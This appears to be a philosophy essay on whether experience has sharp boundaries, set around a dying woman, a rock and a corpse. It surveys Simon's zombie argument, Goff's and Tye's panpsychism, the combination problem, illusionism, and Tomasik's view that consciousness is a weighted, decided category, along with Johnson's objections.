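Simon's own argument starts from the idea that every borderline case has a description that shows why it is borderline. For example, in a room of European men of ordinary height, a man who is 5 feet 10 inches tall is a borderline case of "tall", and anyone who fully understands the word can see why from his height. Just calling him a borderline case would not be enough, because that doesn't explain why he is one.

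The next step uses zombies, beings physically identical to people but without any experience. If zombies are conceivable, then any physical description of a dying brain or a snail could conceivably apply to something that definitely has no experience. The description therefore can't show a competent speaker that the case is borderline. Simon thinks this holds for descriptions of brain damage, fading signals or decreasing complexity.

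Describing borderline cases in terms of experience doesn't help either. Saying that it is vague whether someone feels pain or nothing at all doesn't explain how that could be vague. A person listening to a tone that gets quieter may become unsure whether she hears it, but she might simply not know when her experience of it stopped. Simon concludes that if every borderline case has a suitable description and zombies are conceivable, then experience has no borderline cases.

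Schwitzgebel objects that both arguments move too quickly from the limits of our concepts to the limits of experience. People in 1500 could talk about gold and living things without knowing where either category ended. Some may have thought that lead could change gradually into gold and that a sharp boundary separated living from lifeless things, and both ideas turned out to be largely wrong. We might similarly be able to talk about experience while being wrong about whether it has a sharp boundary.

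Simon partly allows for this. According to Russellian monism, physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is like in itself, and this hidden nature helps explain experience. Simon accepts that if this view is true, we might one day have concepts that reveal borderline cases we can't describe now. His argument therefore makes it reasonable to doubt that experience is vague only if we already know enough about experience to describe any borderline cases.

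Schwitzgebel thinks we probably don't know enough to say whether there can be a sharp line. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2026) lists ten features that experience might have by its nature, one of which is having no borderline cases. He argues that neither looking inward nor analysing the concept can show which of the ten are essential.

### Experience all the way down

Anyone who believes that experience can't be vague and that no tiny step can end it has to reject claim 1. If the woman has experience, so does everything after her in the series. This is one route to panpsychism. Goff takes another in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, starting from the fact that physics doesn't describe the inner nature of matter. We learn from physics that an electron repels other negative charges and resists acceleration, but not what it is in itself. Goff thinks it highly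 probable that its nature involves experience.

Chalmers approaches panpsychism through simple systems. As Schwitzgebel explains, if there is a simplest kind of experience, we should expect it in the simplest kind of sensory system, and a thermostat that registers only "too cold" or "fine" is a good candidate. Chalmers is more cautious about the rock, and would rather say that it may contain systems with experience than that it has experience itself.

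This is a reasonable place to look for the simplest experience, but it gives no independent reason to think a thermostat has any. Someone who accepts borderline cases can stop believing in definite experience long before reaching the thermostat. The second series also continues past the thermostat. If the strip has experience because its bending controls the heating, we have to ask when it loses that experience as we make it stiffer.

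Goff (2013), in *Orthodox property dualism + linguistic theory of vagueness = panpsychism*, gives an argument that applies directly to rocks and corpses. It concerns the view that experience is a non-physical property of physical objects, linked to their physical properties by laws of nature. The main arguments for this view, including one based on zombies, depend on the assumption that the concept of experience reveals what experience is.

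Goff combines this with a popular theory that vagueness comes from language. "Tall" is vague because nobody has decided whether it means at least 6 feet, at least 6 feet 1 inch, or some other exact height. If "has experience" were vague in the same way, it would have several possible exact meanings. And if the concept reveals the nature of experience, we should be able to find those meanings just by thinking about it. Goff can't find any that these dualists could accept, so he concludes that they must accept a sharp line between having experience and lacking it.

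Goff then imagines that God turned Lot's wife into a pillar of salt, as in the biblical story, by altering one particle at a time. If Lot's wife had experience and the pillar didn't, changing a single particle ended it. There would have to be a basic law of nature precise enough to distinguish the arrangements before and after that change. Goff compares this to a law that made blue balloons turn pink only if they contained exactly 42%, 38% and 20% of three kinds of elastic and reached one exact size. We wouldn't believe that such a law was fundamental if we could avoid it.

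Goff concludes that these dualists should accept that the pillar has experience. The same reasoning applies to a rock and to the woman's corpse, but not to single particles, because a law requiring at least four particles for experience would not be implausibly precise.

The argument has limited force for anyone else. A functionalist can accept the theory about language and say that "has experience" has several exact meanings. On this view, we can't discover those meanings by reflection because the concept doesn't reveal what experience is. A dualist can adopt another theory of vagueness, or accept the strangely precise law. Goff answers that the only serious objection to conscious pillars of salt is that they conflict with common sense, which he thinks shouldn't count for much in metaphysics. But his argument relies on our certainty that Lot's wife has experience and on our sense that certain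 laws are absurd. It isn't obvious that these judgments deserve much more trust than the belief that salt feels nothing.

Tye uses panpsychism to avoid this conclusion about salt. He once defended borderline experience, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In his later book, Tye holds that every basic particle has consciousness*, a bare kind of experience without content. Since all particles have it, there is no line between particles with it and particles without it.

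Tye thinks particles pass consciousness* on to a larger system only if they form states that represent something and are ready to guide the system's thoughts and actions. He compares this to a play, which may or may not be elegant as a whole even if every act is. The woman has such states, but rocks and trees don't.

But being ready to guide action is a matter of degree, as Tye accepts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still holds that the transfer to the larger system is sharp, which makes his line as arbitrary as the lines he criticises. Schwitzgebel reads him as allowing that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, in which case whole animals can be borderline cases after all. On either reading, attributing experience to particles does not help us tell when the woman's experience ends.

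### Which collections of matter are subjects

Most panpsychists agree with Tye that a rock has no experience of its own. They regard it as an aggregate, like the crowd at a football match. Every spectator sees the game, but the crowd is not a further thing that also sees it. Panpsychists can therefore keep much of the common view that rocks and corpses lack experience, but only about the objects as wholes.

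The woman also consists of particles, so panpsychists have to explain why she isn't an aggregate as well. This is part of the combination problem, which asks how small subjects could combine to form one larger subject. William James illustrated it in 1890 by imagining twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. Nobody thinks the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together.

Goff proposes to solve this with a relation called phenomenal bonding, which joins subjects into a further subject. To explain the difference between the woman and the rock, the relation has to hold among her particles and not among the rock's. If it were just being close together or exerting forces, it would hold in both. If it is something else, we still need the rule we were looking for, because we need to know which physical arrangements the relation accompanies.

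The table compares several possible rules.

| Which collections form a subject | Awake woman | Corpse | Rock | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every collection | yes | yes | yes | nothing |
| No collection, only single particles | no | no | no | nothing |
| Living organisms | yes | no | no | which processes count as life, and how much of them |
| Systems with states ready to guide action (Tye) | yes | no | no | how ready the states must be |
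| The overlapping set with the highest φₛ | part of her brain | only small parts, if any | probably only small parts | the correct formula for φₛ |

The first two rules require no further choices, but both conflict with the common view. If only single particles are subjects, the woman has no experience. If every collection is a subject, the rock and the corpse have experience, and so does the combination of one of her teeth and a cloud on Jupiter. Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in her body would belong to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ subjects.

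He suggests that the philosopher Luke Roelofs might accept this result. Roelofs uses the term "intelligent subjects" for roughly the things we ordinarily consider conscious, and acknowledges that the term is vague. The rock would then be a subject but not an intelligent one. This avoids an arbitrary line around subjects, but the belief that the woman differs from the rock now depends on the line between intelligent subjects and other subjects, which has borderline cases.

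The other rules in the table match the common view more closely, but other theorists use the same criteria for experience itself. They also lead to the same puzzle, since the woman's particles form a subject and her corpse's don't, yet no tiny change seems able to make the difference. The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory selects an exact set of parts, but if two overlapping sets have nearly the same score, a slight change in one neuron could move experience from one set to the other.

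The panpsychist's rule is therefore no less arbitrary than the criteria it replaces. Panpsychism may still help explain where experience comes from, since experience wouldn't have to emerge from matter that has none. Panpsychists can also say that when the woman dies, a trace of experience remains in her particles. But they must either identify one of the 3.6 billion steps as the point where those particles stop forming a subject, or accept that there is no exact point.

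## Treating the line as a decision

If the dying woman's experience doesn't end at an exact moment, perhaps nature contains no line between having experience and lacking it, and people draw one themselves. Brian Tomasik argues for this view in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He gives the example of a rock on a beach. Most people would say that it isn't a table, but if they ate a picnic off it, they would be using it as one. If two of them still disagreed about whether it was really a table, they would be arguing about a word. Tomasik thinks the same is true of people who disagree about whether an insect or a computer program is really conscious.

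Tomasik doesn't conclude that all answers are equally good. Once people agree on a definition of justice, there is a fact about how just a society is. Similarly, once we decide which physical processes count as experience, scientists can find out whether an insect's brain contains them. But physics doesn't supply the definition. He bases his on ethics, using "conscious emotion" to mean the physical operations he cares about morally. When someone asks him whether a rock is conscious, he asks whether they want to care about the movements of its atoms as though it were.

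This definition seems backwards, since we usually care about a person's pain because it hurts her. If pain were just whatever we cared about, a man who stopped caring about his neighbour could truthfully say the neighbour felt nothing. Muehlhauser, who shares much of Tomasik's outlook, declines to define consciousness this way because it mixes scientific explanation with moral judgment. Tomasik says he could easily use another definition, so the comparison with tables doesn't depend on this one.

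### Illusion, indeterminacy and convention

Illusionists also deny there is a deep line, but they leave less for us to decide. They hold that experience lacks some of the features it seems to have. Muehlhauser explains this with the blind spot, a patch at the back of each eye that has no light-detecting cells. We don't notice a gap in what we see, so scientists have to explain why our visual field seems continuous, not how it is continuous. Muehlhauser thinks our experiences likewise only seem to have intrinsic qualities that no account of the brain's mechanisms could capture. He still believes there is something it is like to be a person, and he doubts there is anything it is like to be a chess-playing computer.

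Frankish thinks people lack phenomenal consciousness, and he describes what they have instead in terms of their dispositions to judge that they are phenomenally conscious. Daniel Dennett, another leading defender of this approach, said in 2017 that it was "a really preposterous mistake" to think one property divides conscious things from the rest. Tomasik added this remark to *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014) in a later update.

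One objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. Illusionists can reply that this illusion is a false judgment, which a brain could form without having the special qualities it judges itself to have. They still have to explain how the brain comes to make that judgment. Muehlhauser cites the critics Marinsek and Gazzaniga, who point out that calling a magic trick an illusion is much easier than explaining how it works. Muehlhauser wants a theory detailed enough for engineers to build a robot that would report having experience because of the same processes that gave it experience.

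An illusionist can treat it as a plain fact that the rock and the corpse lack what the woman has, because neither is disposed to judge anything. We would have to decide only about intermediate cases, such as a snail that reacts to damage but makes no judgments about its own experience.

Papineau's view, that "conscious" might refer either to a biological state or to its function, leaves even less to decide. The rock has neither and the corpse has lost both, so they lack experience under either meaning. We would have to choose between the meanings only for something like a silicon copy of the woman. Tomasik compares such cases to jade, a name that covers two different minerals. He thinks that people who argue about whether the copy is conscious are disputing where to draw a category's boundary, not what the facts are.

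Tomasik's own view allows a choice in every case, even if most are easy. His friend Adriano Mannino objected that a person can define pain by attending to her own and meaning *this*. Tomasik replies that pointing to one electron is enough to define electrons because they are all alike, but that no two minds are exactly alike, so pointing to one's own pain doesn't determine how similar another creature's state must be to count as pain.

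Schwitzgebel's definition uses many examples instead of one, but nearly all of them come from human minds. Tomasik compares this to learning the difference between deciduous and evergreen trees and then having to classify a dandelion. He also questions some of the negative examples. The parts of the human brain that control hormones might be about as sentient as a snail, so it seems premature to treat hormone release as definitely unconscious. He doesn't think agreement on the examples is enough either, since members of a religion can agree on which things have souls.

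These points show that the edges of the concept are uncertain, but the comparison with tables also has to work for clear cases. The woman's headache hurts whatever anyone decides to call it. Tomasik can accept that the processes in her brain, including the ones that make her certain she is in pain, don't depend on our labels. But he denies that there is a further question about whether she is in pain once we have described all these processes. People who disagree with him think there is, and the comparison with tables doesn't give them a reason to change their minds.

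### Weighting the interpretations

In another essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes how someone could make these decisions systematically. He accepts that a physical system has no single correct interpretation as a computation, so he proposes using all the interpretations and giving some more weight than others. If *c*(*p*, *i*) is the computation that system *p* performs under interpretation *i*, then

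value of *p* = Σ *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*),

where the sum covers every interpretation. *V* is how good or bad the computation is, and the weights *w* add up to 1 for each system. A similar sum can score the system for joy, fear or any other emotion.

Simpler interpretations get more weight. Tomasik suggests making the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the physical states into computational ones. Suppose a system has only two interpretations, whose shortest programs are 10 and 13 bits long. The first gets 2³ = 8 times as much weight as the second, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If the system's suffering has a value of −90 under the first interpretation and its enjoyment has a value of +90 under the second, its overall value is (8/9 × −90) + (1/9 × 90) = −80 + 10 = −70.

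Behaviour can help show which interpretation is simpler. In one of Tomasik's examples, a machine repeats an action after receiving the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, but avoids it after receiving 1111, 1011 and 1000. If these are ordinary binary numbers, the machine repeats the action after rewards of 3, 6 and 7 but avoids it after larger rewards of 15, 11 and 8. In a common code for negative numbers, the last three signals stand for −1, −5 and −8, which explains the behaviour much more easily.

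Tomasik also gives more weight to interpretations that would still work if circumstances changed. He doesn't require this, because he shares Bishop's doubt that deleting unused code could affect experience. His view makes this compromise easier, because a person can take unused code into account when deciding how much to care about a machine.

He finds a problem with another way of setting the weights, which treats them as probabilities. By Bayes's rule, an interpretation would gain weight both for being simple and for predicting exactly what the physical system does. With enough observations, the best interpretation might be that the system is computing the laws of physics. That would be true of both the woman and the rock, and the interpretation of her as a person with a headache would lose nearly all its weight.

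### Fitting a classifier to cases already judged

The formula also requires a value for each computation. Tomasik proposes getting these values by building a "sentience classifier", a program that takes a description of a physical system and outputs the system's emotions and a score for how good or bad they are. For a person's brain at an especially joyful moment, it might output "joy" and +100.

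The designer can start from cases she has already judged. Tomasik invents a score of −50 for a person's brain activity during a minute of drowning and −400 for a minute of burning alive. The classifier then searches for features of the brain activity that predict these scores, such as how strongly a punishment signal spreads through the brain. The designer might also revise her first judgment if, for example, she had thought drowning was less bad than some other death but the classifier gave drowning a very low score because of the brain activity involved.

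The cases the designer has judged may leave many other cases undecided. Suppose the classifier uses only the strength of the punishment signal, *x*, which is 1 in drowning, 2 in burning, and 0 in a rock or a corpse. She scores the rock and the corpse at 0. The formulas −50*x*³ and 100*x* − 150*x*² both fit all four cases exactly. But for an animal with *x* = ½, the first gives −6.25 and the second gives +12.5, so the animal is suffering slightly under the first formula and enjoying itself under the second. Judging more rocks and corpses wouldn't help, because both formulas give 0 when *x* is 0.

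The designer also has to choose which features to compare and how closely they must match. Tomasik imagines training different classifiers on a single example, his own body.

| What the classifier compares | Required match | What it might count as sentient besides him |
|---|---|---|
| Internal functions, with biological inputs and outputs | exact | some cyborg versions of him |
| Internal functions, with biological inputs and outputs | approximate | many animals |
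| Internal functions, with any inputs and outputs | exact | digital copies of him and, very weakly, chance systems such as the economy of Bolivia |
| Internal functions, with any inputs and outputs | approximate | people, animals, computer programs and perhaps crude physical processes |

Tomasik prefers the last design, but he doesn't claim to have discovered that it is correct. On his view, someone who preferred the second would not be making a factual mistake.

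### What follows for the rock and the corpse

Tomasik's weights greatly reduce the effect of Putnam's mappings but don't eliminate it. The shortest translation program can contain the automaton's rules, compute each step from them, and use the rock only to keep time, so it doesn't have to list every step of the run. The penalty therefore depends mainly on the length of the rules. Rules of 1,000 bits reduce the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, and a description of the woman's brain would be far longer. The short rule that reads her living neurons' firing as 1 and silence as 0 avoids this penalty.

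Simple computations are harder to dismiss. Any object implements an automaton that changes state once, if we count everything before noon as the first state and everything after noon as the second. This mapping is short and perfectly reliable. Each such computation might have almost no value, but there are so many that Tomasik takes seriously the possibility that together they matter more than complex minds. If someone treated each of the 10²⁷ atoms in a rock as a separate system and gave each 10⁻²⁰ of the concern she gives a person, the rock would matter to her as much as ten million people.

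Tomasik cares so little about the movements in a rock that he thinks he can probably ignore them. He adds that he wouldn't know whether smashing rocks made their experiences better or worse.

Tomasik is firmer about corpses. In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, he describes the disgust people feel when they see someone cut open a dead animal as misfired sympathy, because no one is there to feel it. He also says that patients under general anaesthesia have no conscious feelings. Yet in *Flavors of Computation*, he attributes some degree of consciousness to every physical system, including whatever is still going on in an anaesthetised brain. These claims are compatible if "no feelings" means too little to matter, but then he has chosen a threshold that places the corpse and the patient below it.

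Tomasik uses tables again to answer Putnam's argument that functionalism makes everything conscious. A sculptor could carve a table out of any large enough block of stone, so in a sense every block already contains one. But nobody concludes from this that being a table has nothing to do with shape. We call something a table when it is natural to see it as one, and he thinks we should treat computations the same way. This is a good answer if experience, like being a table, can depend partly on what we find natural. It doesn't help a functionalist who thinks the woman would have a headache no matter how natural anyone found that description of her brain.

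### Why the concept might break up

Muehlhauser expects "consciousness" to turn out more like "life" than like "water". Water is H₂O, which gives the word a fairly sharp boundary. Biologists found no single ingredient that made things alive, and came to identify life with a group of features. Muehlhauser thinks scientists will similarly replace the everyday idea of consciousness with many capacities and ways of representing the world, each of which varies along several dimensions. He assumes this with moderate confidence and doesn't try to prove it.

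He expects blurry boundaries within one person as well as between species. As a teenager playing basketball, he sometimes twisted his ankle and felt the pain only when play stopped. He thinks the processing before he noticed the injury was probably unconscious, but allows that part of his brain may have felt the pain before he was aware of it.

He also describes a patient, Dee Fletcher, whose case shows how one ordinary ability can turn out to be two. After carbon monoxide poisoning, she could no longer see shapes. When researchers asked her to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, she did no better than chance. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly before her hand arrived. So whether she could see the slot depends on which of these abilities we mean.

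Muehlhauser thinks that if consciousness breaks up in this way, there will be little point in arguing about where it begins. We could instead ask which of the capacities we care about and why. Moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count morally, might also come in degrees or have blurry boundaries. Its boundary might also differ from that of consciousness, since he suspects he wouldn't care about a creature whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant.

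For now, Muehlhauser still estimates how likely different animals are to be conscious, and thinks it more likely than not for fish but unlikely for insects. These estimates are hard to interpret if the boundary is blurry, because a 30% chance that a bee is conscious is different from a bee being 30% of the way to a clear case of consciousness. Further evidence might remove the uncertainty without changing how close the bee is to a clear case. Muehlhauser accepts that this fuzziness makes the question hard even to formulate.

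### Johnson's objections

Johnson, who devised the popcorn example, argued in 2017 that Tomasik switches between a strong claim and a weak one. In Johnson's account, Tomasik relies on people's belief that suffering is real and terrible when he urges them to prevent it, but says it has no objective definition when someone asks what it is. Johnson imagines campaigners who say that something called "gnireffus" is the worst thing in the universe but that nobody can determine objectively which things have it. He thinks we would be right to object to such a campaign.

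Max Daniel, who worked with Tomasik, replied that we should be able to talk sensibly about suffering without an exact definition, as we do about tables. Tomasik adds that an exact definition wouldn't make us care. Even if physicists discovered a "pain particle", we would still have to decide whether it mattered. These replies are convincing for cases everyone already agrees on, such as a person on fire. Johnson is concerned with unfamiliar cases, such as simulated brains and video game characters, where we can't rely on the ordinary use of the word "suffering".

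Johnson's other main objection is that, on this view, no fact could settle a dispute about suffering. Tomasik and Yudkowsky both think that experience consists of computation, but Tomasik believed that animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky was confident that they don't, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Even if the two agreed about everything in a pig's brain, they could still disagree about whether the pig suffered. According to Johnson, Tomasik's view implies that neither would be mistaken.

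Tomasik points out that part of such a dispute is factual. Scientists can investigate whether an insect's brain represents its own emotional signals. He thinks the rest is a disagreement about how we should treat the animal, and hopes that people will come closer together as they weigh their empathy, their opposition to discrimination and what they learn about the brain. Johnson answers that people can expect to converge only if there is a truth to converge on. That is too strong, because similar feelings or shared laws can also lead people to agree, though that kind of agreement wouldn't show that they were right about the pig.

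No other theory currently settles the dispute about pigs either. A dualist or a panpsychist also needs a rule for which creatures suffer. But they can say there is an answer they haven't found, whereas on Tomasik's view, there is nothing left to find once we know the facts about the pig's brain. Functionalists don't have to agree with him, because if they found the exact function that constitutes suffering, whether a pig had it would be an objective question.

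Johnson also doubts the comparison with life. Biologists broke life down into parts they understood, while attempts to do the same for consciousness have left people such as Muehlhauser less certain about what matters. Johnson thinks this might be because consciousness is a single real thing that doesn't break down. But the brain might also just be harder to understand than a cell, so the lack of progress is weak evidence for either view.

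### Whether experience is still nontrivial

If everything is conscious to some degree, then being conscious to some degree is a trivial property. Tomasik accepts that almost every concept applies to everything to some degree. For example, an atom is very slightly like a table because it has mass and can be stacked. Muehlhauser complained in a conversation with him that this makes panpsychism an uninformative case of the idea that everything is a little like everything else.

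Experience becomes nontrivial again if it means having more than a certain degree of consciousness. The woman could score above the threshold, and the rock and the corpse below it. The physical differences behind those scores exist however we define experience. For example, her neurons respond to one another and the corpse's don't. But two people who agree about all of this can still choose different thresholds or classifiers, so the division depends both on what the objects are like and on what the rule's designer decided to count.

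A classifier that gave the awake woman's headache a score of zero would fail on the cases people used to build it, so hardly anyone would accept it. Almost any classifier built from human cases will also put the rock and the corpse far below her. The designer's choice matters most for bees, snails and computer programs, which resemble people in some ways and not in others.

Whether experience is also a substantive property depends on how much the things above the threshold have in common. Tomasik doesn't think consciousness is a hodgepodge, even on his view. In humans, wide broadcasting of information in the brain separates Schwitzgebel's positive examples from his negative ones fairly well. Tomasik expects the grouping to become less natural for things less like humans, but admits he might be wrong and the everyday concept could match a real division in nature surprisingly closely.
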